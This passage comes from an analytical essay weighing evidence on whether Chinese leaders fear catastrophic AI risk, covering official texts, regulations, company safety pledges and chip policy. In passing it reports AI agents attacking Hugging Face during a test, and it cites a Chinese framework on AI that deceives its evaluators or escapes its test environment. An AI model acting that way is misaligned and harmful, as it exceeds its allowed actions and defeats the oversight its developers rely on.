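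Colville also predicts that China won't reverse its policy of open release, calling a U-turn "an impossibility". Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which makes it hard to keep the models away from terrorists, and Xi has promised the world more of the same. If Beijing did reverse the policy, Colville would be wrong about that. But when Arcesati discussed media reports in July 2026 that some restrictions might be coming, she couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about AI behaving dangerously or a wish to stop know-how leaking to foreigners. A hawk could accept that the U-turn had happened and attribute it entirely to protecting know-how.

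Colville ends by telling his readers to test their assumptions against China's conduct "and hope to be surprised". Few people on the doubting side say as much, but he leaves readers to decide what would be surprising.

### A doubter who listed his tests

One of the most specific lists came from a commenter in an online discussion of whether American or Chinese AI would be safer. The commenter, who thought China was racing ahead blindly, asked four questions. Where were China's counterparts to the British and American government safety institutes, and to independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models? Which notable Chinese scientists had publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity? Had any Chinese lab published a safety plan as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic? Had anyone at a Chinese lab resigned in protest?

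Another commenter answered by citing the summary of a May 2024 Concordia AI report, but admitted to not having read the full report. According to the summary, nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month dealt with the safety of the most advanced AI, and Chinese experts were discussing "red lines" for AI systems. Someone else noted that a dean at Tsinghua University had signed a well-known statement on extinction risk.

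The doubter called the answer very helpful and conceded that some people in China shared the concern. But the doubter said the activity was small, mostly echoed Western ideas, and came more from academics and local governments than from the heads of leading labs.

Most of this is reasonable. A count of papers doesn't answer a question about resignations, and the doubter had asked about labs from the start. But the complaint about echoing the West was new. A Chinese lab that copied Anthropic's safety plan word for word would have passed the original third test but failed the amended one. Changing a test isn't necessarily cheating, because people often discover what they care about only when they see an example that doesn't satisfy them. But it means nobody else can know what would be enough to change the doubter's mind.

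The four tests also differ in how informative they could be. By mid-2025, CnAISDA and a risk framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published with Concordia had provided partial answers to the first and third. The resignation test is much less informative. Chinese authorities suspended a law professor's account for criticising surveillance, so an engineer who quit over safety would have strong reasons to do so quietly. Public resignations are therefore unlikely whether or not people inside the labs are worried, and their absence is even weaker evidence of what Xi thinks.

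### What hawks have asked for

Many of the hawks' demands are addressed to Washington. Dario Amodei wants limits on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Beijing can't satisfy a demand that Congress tighten export controls, so these demands don't identify anything China could do to change the hawks' views.

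Amodei's case also rests less on Chinese insincerity than the label "hawk" suggests, though he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026). In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He singles out China because it is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and has an autocratic government that runs "a high-tech surveillance state".

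Even if Xi proved beyond doubt that he was afraid of losing control of AI, that worry would be just as strong, because a surveillance state can guard against runaway AI and still use obedient AI to watch its citizens. For someone who reasons this way, evidence on claims (a) and (b) could change the case for a deal but not the case for an American lead. Probably nothing Beijing could do, short of becoming a democracy, would change this person's mind about the American lead.

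Amodei warns that projects linked to the Party will "pull ahead" if America slows down by more than its lead. This part of his argument does depend on Chinese intentions, because it assumes that those projects wouldn't slow down too. A verified halt at a leading Chinese lab would be direct evidence against that assumption.

Amodei does change his mind on other subjects. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, he told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five companies in America and now one in China could make models at or near the frontier. He still supported chip controls, and in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he had written that the releases made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". A policy can become more urgent when a rival turns out to be stronger, but a DeepSeek failure might also have been taken as support for the controls. This shows why evidence about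 Chinese capability rarely brings the camps together.

Amodei's larger change came in 2026. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to learn much from. AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face then persuaded him that slowing did make sense. In November, he added that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is a full update condition, although it sets no threshold. The evidence it requires is about the technology rather than China's leaders, and could come from a lab in California.

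A hawk might also change policy without any news from Beijing. In its study of an American slowdown, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now, if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. Suppose that learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. A hawk persuaded by this could support some slowing at home without trusting Beijing any more than before.

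The hawks' statements about a deal with China are preconditions for making one. Amodei wants any coordination with authoritarian governments to take verification seriously. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools for checking on AI development would let both countries slow down without having "to naively trust one another". If the tools work, claim (c), that Beijing would keep its word unobserved, hardly matters. This makes verification attractive, but it also means a hawk could accept it without changing his mind.

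Amodei's plan for American companies suggests what adequate checking might involve. He wants outside evaluators to work in each lab with an employee's access, verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. If Beijing let foreign evaluators work at DeepSeek on those terms, he would find it hard to call the arrangement too weak, since Anthropic has accepted it for itself. But the arrangement might not raise his opinion of China's leaders.

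Beijing has some reason to care about the answer. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Governments do negotiate with people who insult them, but a concession is worth less to a government if it does not improve the other side's opinion. Chinese state media have already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

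### Predictions that could embarrass someone

Some hawks and their allies have committed themselves indirectly by predicting what Beijing will do. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, says that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that America must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If China did accept such terms, the prediction would be wrong, and hawks would have trouble dismissing so enormous a sacrifice as a gesture. But China is more likely to refuse, which would reveal almost nothing about its leaders' fears. A government sincerely afraid of catastrophe might also refuse to stay second forever, particularly to a country whose leading AI executives call China a grave danger.

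Hanania asks why Beijing hasn't slowed AI research if its leaders fear catastrophe, so a forced slowdown would presumably change his view. He doesn't say how soon fearful leaders would have acted, so anyone who believes they are afraid can always reply that it's still early.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay argues for an AI Manhattan Project to keep America dominant, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Transformer says his case rests partly on a forecast that the Party will wake up to AGI. That forecast would have failed if AGI were close and Beijing still treated it as one goal among many. Until then, continued calm in Beijing is compatible with the forecast, because the Party may not have recognized AGI's importance yet.

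### The statements side by side

| Who and when | Observation named | Claim | Threshold or deadline | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, 2023 | None; asks how fast a state could seize AI talent and compute | (d) | Neither | None of the three: an open question |
| ChinaTalk, early 2025 | Radical centralising of resources with a change of tone | (d) | Neither | Indicator |
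| The Wire China (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke), 2025 | None stated | (d) | Neither | None |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Alarm in Beijing at an American lead | Belief in superintelligence, part of (a) and (d) | A lead of one to two years; no deadline | Implied indicator |
| AI Frontiers, 2025 | Companies keep their safety commitments | (b) | Neither | Indicator |
| AI Frontiers, 2025 | CnAISDA gains a domestic role | (a), (b) | Neither | Indicator, close to an update condition |
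| Forum commenter, about 2025 | Safety institutes, scientists' warnings, lab safety plans, protest resignations | (a), mostly for labs and scientists | "As detailed as" American plans; no deadline | Indicators |
| China Media Project (Colville), late 2025 | Safety failures in Chinese models | (b) | Neither | Indicator |
| China Media Project (Colville), late 2025 | A U-turn on open release, which he calls impossible | (b) | Neither | Prediction |
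| DigiChina (Arcesati), July 2026 | More safety research or tighter regulation | (a) | Neither | Indicator |
| DigiChina (Lu), July 2026 | Words become action | (b) | Neither | Indicator |
| DigiChina (Schaefer), July 2026 | More countries join China's AI organisation | None of the four | "Broader range"; no deadline | Update condition on another subject |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | None; asks Washington to control chips | None of the four | Neither | None: a demand on the US |
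| Amodei, September 2026 | Compliance that outsiders can verify | (c) | Neither | Precondition |
| Amodo, 2026 | Working verification tools | (c) | Neither | Precondition |
| Hanania, September 2026 | Beijing slows AI research | (a) | Neither | Implied indicator |
| Salib, October 2026 | China accepts permanent second place | (b) | "Permanently"; no deadline | Prediction |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Evidence that AI cannot be built safely | None of the four | Neither | Update condition about AI |

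Only two of these statements are conditions for changing a view, and neither is about whether China's leaders fear catastrophe. None has a deadline. Any thresholds are usually comparative, such as "broader" or "as detailed as", so the two camps could argue for years over whether they had been met.

### Why vagueness suits both camps

Analysts have reason to avoid giving numbers because they could be proved wrong. Hawks have a more respectable reason, which is that if they announce what would convince them, a cynical government in Beijing will know what to fake and roughly how much it has to spend. If a hawk says that a safety institute with a large budget would convince him, Beijing can build one. Most of the indicators in the table would be easy to fake in this way, but lost training time and foreign access to labs would not.

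It isn't difficult to write a condition that is hard to fake. A hawk who gives claim (b) a 10% chance might say he will go up to 40% if foreign evaluators spend a year inside a leading Chinese lab before the end of 2028, and down to 7% if they don't. These figures are invented. Under the rule about expected evidence, they fit his current 10% only if he now sees about a 1 in 11 chance that Beijing will agree. If he privately thinks the chance is 1 in 100, a drop to 7% is too large for an outcome he already expected, and he should fall only to about 9.7%.

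An advocate who puts the probability at 60% could also say by what year the domestic testing body should have held back a Chinese model for being dangerous, and how far that estimate would fall if it hadn't. ChinaTalk could specify a cluster size and which Party document would count as a change of tone.

None of this would work for claim (c), about keeping an agreement that nobody can check, because outsiders can ordinarily observe Beijing only when it might expect to be seen. The preconditions in the table are attempts to avoid having to settle that claim. The closest thing to direct evidence would be later records, defectors or leaks showing whether China's leaders had kept a promise they thought nobody could check.

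## Official warnings and binding limits on Chinese labs

Official Chinese texts on AI range from nonbinding speeches to licensing rules that can keep a chatbot off the market. As of December 2026, the rules with penalties mostly concerned what chatbots tell the public, while none of the texts about losing control of AI carried any penalties.

Hawks and cooperation advocates can each quote evidence that supports their view. For both, the weight of an act depends on how much it requires Beijing to give up, what other motives could explain it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

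### A warning in the Party's theory journal

*Qiushi* is the journal in which the Party explains its thinking to its officials. On 16 November 2026 it warned of an "intelligence explosion", which usually means a process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. According to jacquesthibs, the article said that AI in such a process could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

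Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. A sceptic can answer that the Politburo may not have adopted a view published in a journal. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase as the looser "intelligence burst", which might only mean that AI is advancing very quickly. The sentence about human survival is alarming under either reading, though.

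Beijing gave up almost nothing by printing the article. It is a little more informative because it was written in Chinese for the country's own officials, and a government that only wanted to reassure Americans would more naturally address them in English. On the other hand, the issue came out three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. This could be a coincidence, since *Qiushi* appears on fixed dates twice a month, but the editors did choose which issue to put the article in. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems generous. It would raise the hawk's probability in the earlier example from 10% to about 14%, and the advocate's from 60% to about 69%.

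Other 2026 articles from the same publisher make it harder to treat this one as the Party line. In May, Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), repeated Xi's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for China. A month later, in a sister magazine, the scholar Yang Jianlei (杨, 2026) described AI as a tool with no independent mind. His essay, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), listed panic about "machines replacing humans" among the confusions that could lead to strategic misjudgment. He may have been thinking partly of jobs, but an official who believed the essay would not expect AI to acquire goals of its own.

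The tone changed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong (钟, 2026) compared the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do it. The commentary drew a fairly sophisticated lesson from the attack, that making each instruction safe doesn't make the final result safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into something its designers never imagined.

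Zhong concluded that a growing number of people see loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. Instead, Zhong argued, governments should speed up regulation while development continues. The commentary blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and cited the attack as proof of where that leads. This argument suits Beijing whether or not the writer is frightened.

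It's reasonable to guess that the July attack alarmed the Party, because these texts went from dismissal in June to acceptance in July to a warning about human survival in November. But the texts have different authors, and a website commentary ranks well below an article in the journal itself.

Two later texts fit the guess less well. The 1 December issue of *Qiushi* led with an article by Xi about managing the internet. According to HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文*, a Hong Kong news report, Xi describes AI as a source of deepfakes, data leaks and addictive products, and calls for labels on AI-generated content. The article is a speech from November 2025 on a different subject, so its omission of runaway AI is weak evidence.

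The other text is harder to set aside because its subject was new threats to national security. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, published it in late November on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. He urged officials to prepare for the worst and wanted faster legislation on AI. But according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), the AI harms he named were deepfakes, the manipulation of people's thinking, and biased algorithms. He apparently didn't repeat *Qiushi*'s warning of ten days earlier, though his article was an obvious place to do so.

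If the November article signaled a change of policy, the warning about human survival should appear in documents that rank above a journal article, such as the official summary of a Politburo meeting or the draft of a law. If it doesn't appear in one within a year, it will seem more likely that the article expressed the journal's own view.

State media can also publish a call to slow down without endorsing it. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Zeng told a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, why safety should come first. An editor's note said that the views expressed were not necessarily those of *China Daily*. The disclaimer is standard, but it separates Zeng's position from the government's, and the government has not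 adopted his position since.

### What Xi has said about control

Safety was the second of four points Xi made about AI at the World AI Conference in July. Zhong lists them in order: openness and innovation, awareness of risk so that AI stays "safe and controllable", exchange between civilisations, and better global governance.

In Chinese industrial policy, "controllable" often describes technology that China can make without relying on foreigners, and Yang uses it this way when he writes about chips and software. Xi used the word alongside a call for awareness of risk, so he more likely meant that people should be able to control the AI. Even so, officials could satisfy his request for "controllable" AI by buying Chinese chips.

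The public learned of Xi's November remarks mostly from Americans. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed not to leave military decisions to machines alone. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese government's account of the talks is brief and adds little. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is also weak evidence for claim (b), since most commanders would want to keep that authority even if they had never worried about AI escaping human control.

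### Fear for the Party

Many of these statements are also motivated by concern for the Party's control. According to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026), Chen Yixin, the state security minister, has warned that AI poses an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and to political stability. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve that control.

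An advocate of cooperation can reasonably argue that a treaty partner's motives hardly matter if they lead to the same behaviour. If nobody can control an AI, the Party can't either, so even leaders who care only about staying in power have a reason to prevent such an AI.

But they often lead to different behaviour. Fear for the Party gives Beijing a reason to control what reaches the public, where an AI system could spread criticism or help people organise. Loss of control can begin inside a company, with a model the public has never used. The Hugging Face attack began that way, during a test that included a model OpenAI hadn't released. Fear for the Party also gives Beijing a reason to want very capable AI, provided it is obedient. Fu himself proposes a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time, along with stronger central leadership by the Party.

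So a hawk and an advocate could agree that Xi is afraid of AI and still disagree about claim (b). One way to distinguish the two fears is to look at which AI systems the state regulates.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The Cyberspace Administration released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The risks it names include AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators, or escapes its test environment. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers were warning about. "Preparing" overstates what the framework does, because a company breaks no law by ignoring it.

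Still, political censorship doesn't explain this list, because someone who only wants chatbots to follow the official line on Taiwan has little reason to care whether a model can recognise that it is being tested. The framework's drafters evidently follow the technical research on losing control, and thought its findings worth bringing to Chinese developers' attention.

The Cyberspace Administration has other motives for publishing a well-informed framework. China wants a say in global AI standards, and it would have less of one if its regulator ignored the dangers everyone else was discussing. The agency also competes with other Chinese agencies. A government unwilling to give up anything for safety would have both motives too, so the framework's likelihood ratio is low, though probably higher than that of a speech that merely mentions safety.

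Guidance in China sometimes becomes something companies can't ignore. In February 2024 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published technical requirements for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). These were the basis for the national standard that Alex Colville, then at the China Media Project, described as putting "core socialist values" first. Companies use the requirements to prepare the safety assessment that regulators expect before a chatbot launches.

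The 2024 requirements tell companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. But the appendix lists 31 risks for companies to test for, such as subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy, and none of them is about losing control of AI. To pass one of the main tests, a company must sample at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

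Advocates could predict that regulators will add version 3.0's three dangers to that list within two years. Before launching a model, a company would then have to show that the model did not deceive its evaluators. Outsiders could verify the change by reading the new standard, but they would still need to find out whether regulators had ever failed a company. Two years would be a fair deadline because the 2024 requirements became a national standard in a little over one.

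### What the binding rules cover

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They require companies to uphold core socialist values. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order companies to fix violations and can suspend their services.

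The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover research or a company's internal use of its models. Regulators added this exemption to the final text after companies and academics had criticised the draft, published three months earlier, as too strict.

If a Chinese lab had run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the Measures would not have covered its unreleased model. They also do not cover a model that a lab uses only to help build the next one, which is where an intelligence explosion would presumably start. Other Chinese laws, including those against hacking, would apply once the model had attacked somebody, but by then it would be too late for a safety assessment to prevent the attack.

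Baidu, one of China's most important technology companies, is the usual example of how much the licensing system can hurt. It unveiled its ERNIE Bot in March 2023, amid worldwide excitement about ChatGPT, but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August. Five months was a long wait in that market. ERNIE Bot's delay is therefore better evidence on the first of the three questions than any speech by Xi.

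It fails on the second question. Suppose a Chinese government that feared catastrophe had a 95% chance of delaying ERNIE Bot. A government without that fear, but with China's usual attitude to political speech, would surely have delayed it too, since a chatbot can discuss Tiananmen Square with millions of people. If its chance was also 95%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the delay is not evidence for or against claim (b), however much money Baidu lost. These figures are also invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the delay informative.

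Licensing does show that Beijing has the capacity to test models before launch. Officials already examine them, and companies are used to waiting for approval. An advocate can fairly argue that China could require tests for dangerous capabilities more easily than most countries, because it would only need to add them to an existing review. To a hawk, this makes the lack of such a requirement look worse, since the government has already written a framework describing these tests and has had time to add them.

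The State Council, China's cabinet, has shown that it is willing to slow parts of the AI industry for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter Colville now writes as an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes opinions on AI and jobs that the council issued on 24 October. The council asks provinces to be "steady and cautious" about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. It also requires officials to assess the risk to jobs before they approve an AI project that could put many people out of work.

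Colville doubts that Beijing's request for caution about the pace of AI in factories will work well, because employment data in China is unreliable and companies have often found ways around laws meant to protect jobs. Beijing made no comparable request about training more powerful models, most likely because unemployment is a familiar danger to the Party and runaway AI isn't yet. That fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers think the catastrophe is a long way off. But the request is evidence against the idea that Beijing would never slow AI for any reason, since it asks for a small slowdown.

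### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments from an industry alliance run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, and be more open about what they found. The institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, called for faster AI development in his *Qiushi* article. The two aims are compatible, but his article suggests that the institute did not intend the commitments to slow development.

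Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. The commitments are slightly better evidence about the government than purely private promises would be, because officials thought them worth organising. But they don't show whether those officials would mind if a company broke its promise. DeepSeek's absence from the renewed list in July 2025 had no visible consequences for the company.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, promising to publish a plan that said which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached them. Three of the signatories were Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI. By late 2025, the American testing group METR counted twelve companies with a published plan, all of them among the 17 non-Chinese signatories.

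If the eight missing companies had been picked at random from the twenty, all three Chinese ones would have been among them only about 5% of the time, so the difference between Chinese and foreign companies is probably real. Size may explain part of it, because all three were young companies with far less money than Google or Microsoft, and the French start-up Mistral wasn't on METR's list either. But Cohere and Magic are small too, and both published plans. Overall, the Chinese companies seem to have done worse than their foreign peers, though many of those also broke the promise.

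More encouragingly, Concordia AI's 2026 count found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported the results of safety evaluations. But a company can report a safety evaluation without having tested for anything catastrophic, since the term also covers tests of whether a chatbot insults people. For claim (a), the only results of much interest are from tests of whether a model will help make a pathogen, deceive people or escape.

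Outsiders are unusually well placed to verify these reports because they can download many of the models, run the same tests and compare the results. They can't do this with most of the best American models, which stay on their owners' computers.

Moonshot AI appears to have gone further than reporting. According to Colville, it removed dangerous data about cyberattacks from a recent model's training data. The model still came within a few points of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on a key benchmark of cyber skill. Moonshot deserves some credit for trying, since leaving out useful data can make a model worse at ordinary programming. But the result suggests that removing data is not enough to keep a capable model from being dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who plans to release one for download.

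Moonshot's decision is evidence about Xi only if someone in government asked for it. A company that wants foreign customers has its own reasons to avoid being known for a hacking tool. If we learned that regulators had told Moonshot to remove the data and its competitors to do the same, this case would go from the weakest evidence in this record to nearly the strongest.

### The order that has not come

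The most informative evidence about claim (b) would be an order that stops a leading Chinese lab from training or releasing a model, at serious commercial cost, because officials think people might lose control of it. The earlier example gave a halt a likelihood ratio of 10, assuming a cynical government had only a 2% chance of ordering one for any reason in a given year.

The history of Chinese technology companies makes 2% look low. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before it was due to raise about $35 billion. The following July, they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from China's app stores within days of its listing in New York. Both decisions had to do with financial risk, data security and companies that seemed to be challenging the government's authority, rather than fear of a catastrophe. The government might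 well restrict an AI lab for similar reasons.

If the cynical government's chance of ordering a halt were 10%, and the sincere government's stayed at 20%, the ratio would fall to 2. The reason given for the order therefore matters as much as the money lost. An order would be far more convincing if it named the test that the model had failed, applied to every lab whose models failed the same test, and let work resume once the lab had fixed the problem. A government punishing a founder over a grudge would have trouble meeting all three conditions. The order would be more convincing still if the state owned part of the lab, as it now does with DeepSeek, because the state would then share the loss.

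No such order seems to have become public by December 2026. Beijing could have given one in secret, but an argument in the press in late November gives some indirect evidence. The *New York Times* published an opinion piece headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, says the piece predicts that China will panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and tells Americans who fear losing their lead to be patient. *Global Times* dismissed the piece as "a work of fiction". An existing order would have supported the prediction, but the piece described the clampdown as still to come.

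Like many forecasts in this debate, this one is weak because "just wait" sets no deadline. A version with a deadline would be useful, since this is one of the few predictions that would clearly count against the hawks' view if it came true.

The newspaper's reply also weakens the hawks' argument that Beijing professes restraint to lull America. Beijing professes concern about AI risk but hardly claims to be holding back. A government trying to lull Americans would want them to expect a Chinese slowdown, but this English-language, Party-controlled newspaper told foreign readers that the idea was absurd and boasted of China's "fast, steady pace". The foreign ministry had already called American proposals for a slowdown fearmongering.

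This weakens the theory that Chinese warnings are bait. It doesn't support claim (b) and arguably counts against it, because when a government openly refuses to slow down, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't intend to.

### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

The July 2026 reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to Chinese models are the closest thing to a restriction on releases. Arcesati left open whether the motive was concern about dangerous AI or about losing know-how, and the public evidence since those reports doesn't settle the question.

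Official enthusiasm for open release continued. The World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration co-hosts, made open source (the free sharing of software, including AI models) a key theme in early November. Colville quotes a claim from the conference that open source "reflects the magnanimity of traditional Chinese culture". The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers also defend the practice on safety grounds, arguing that security teams can inspect downloadable models and adapt them for defence. A government planning to end open release out of fear would probably start preparing people for the change, but the conference promoted the practice.

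If the limits do come, their details should reveal which worry produced them.

| Feature of the restriction | If Beijing fears dangerous AI | If Beijing fears losing know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Chinese and foreign users alike, apart from vetted ones | Foreigners |
| Which models | Those that fail tests for hacking or weapons knowledge | The most advanced, dangerous or not |
| What else companies must hold back | Little besides the models | Research papers, training methods, perhaps staff who want to travel |
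| What would end it | Better safeguards | Rivals catching up by themselves |

The second column initially favors hawks because worry about losing know-how has precedent. According to news reports in 2025, DeepSeek restricted foreign travel by some employees, which would do nothing to make its models safer. Officials could also have both motives, and those who wanted to protect trade secrets would find safety a respectable reason to give. The stated reason would therefore be poor evidence by itself. It would be more useful to know whether people in China could still download a model that people in the United States could not.

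## Compute restraint and signs of a hidden race

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, enough electricity to run them, and the money to pay for both. Compute, meaning the chips and the time they spend running, looks like a better measure of Beijing's intentions than anything Chinese officials write, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, and a government that leaves chips unused forgoes what they could have produced. Even DeepSeek, which became known for cheap models, turned away outside investors for years but dropped that policy in 2026, partly to pay for computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

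The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, so China could look restrained in its use of compute even if its leaders wanted to race.

### How export controls spoil the yardstick

Suppose Chinese companies could buy any chips they liked, and a year went by in which none of them built a giant training cluster. A government willing to accept losses for the sake of safety, as claim (b) has it, might produce that result with a probability of 60%, and an unwilling one with a probability of 10%. The likelihood ratio would be 6, enough to move a hawk from 10% to 40%. Now suppose that export controls are tight. The willing government produces the same result with a probability of 95%, and the unwilling one with a probability of 90%, because neither has the chips. The ratio falls to about 1.06 and the hawk stays where he was. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier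 ones.)

Hawks who support the controls are therefore giving up one of the best tests of their own view. They may be right to, since it would be odd to supply a rival with chips only to learn how it would use them. But they can't cite the lack of a Chinese slowdown order as proof of indifference without asking how much AI development there was to slow down. Cooperation advocates, for their part, shouldn't count limits that Washington imposed as restraint by Beijing.

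The shortage also makes Chinese labs harder to judge on safety. Several people at Chinese labs told Asia Society that companies short of compute are more likely to cut corners on testing. Anyone who wants to buy American chips has an interest in making this argument, but it could still be true. A lab might skip a dangerous-capability test because it doesn't care about the result, or because it needs the chips for paying customers.

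### The H200 chips that Beijing kept out

Washington accidentally ran a partial version of the missing test for most of 2026. Donald Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. The terms were strict. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

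Relatively few H200s reached the mainland. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had seen a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese as they tried to build their own "chip stack" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He thought they were probably many years behind.

Bessent is probably right about Beijing's motive, but "paucity of orders" is misleading. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes a congressional report on the licences. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, and by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Applications and approvals aren't firm orders or sales, but Nvidia and AMD evidently expected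 Chinese customers to want the chips.

The Chinese government wanted them less. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Then it stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive didn't explain why.

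Six hundred thousand chips would fill six clusters of the size that American companies were building in early 2025. Leaving that much computing power in a warehouse is a far larger sacrifice than any Beijing has made by publishing a framework or a warning. If the size of the sacrifice were all that mattered, this would be the best evidence for claim (b) in the record.

China's rejection of Nvidia's H200 chips is poor evidence that its leaders fear catastrophic AI risk, because the motive seems to be self-reliance. As early as December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was turning the H200 down because it wanted "semiconductor independence" and to support Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Eastland (2025), in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, adds that Beijing was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for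 Chinese chipmakers. A government that kept foreign chips out because it feared powerful AI would be unlikely to subsidize domestic replacements.

A government that wanted less AI development would also not complain when Washington cut the chip supply further, since it could let the Americans take the blame. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Chinese officials had warned against further limits on chip exports the previous week, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

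So the refusal is almost no evidence either way about fear. It is better evidence on claim (d), about racing. A government that expected the race to end within two years would want every chip it could get and worry about Huawei's sales later. Keeping 600,000 chips out makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which dependence on American suppliers is the bigger danger.

A hawk can fairly reply that the H200s mattered less than you would expect from their number, because Chinese labs were using better chips elsewhere. Asia Society found in July that the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, which the labs accessed through partners abroad. But the November rule, if it works, will end that access. If Beijing is still refusing H200s at the end of 2027, with no good foreign chips to rent and Huawei's still inferior, it would be very hard to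 describe China as sprinting. If Beijing lets them in within months (and Washington allows it), the hawk's explanation will look more plausible.

### What would count as restraint

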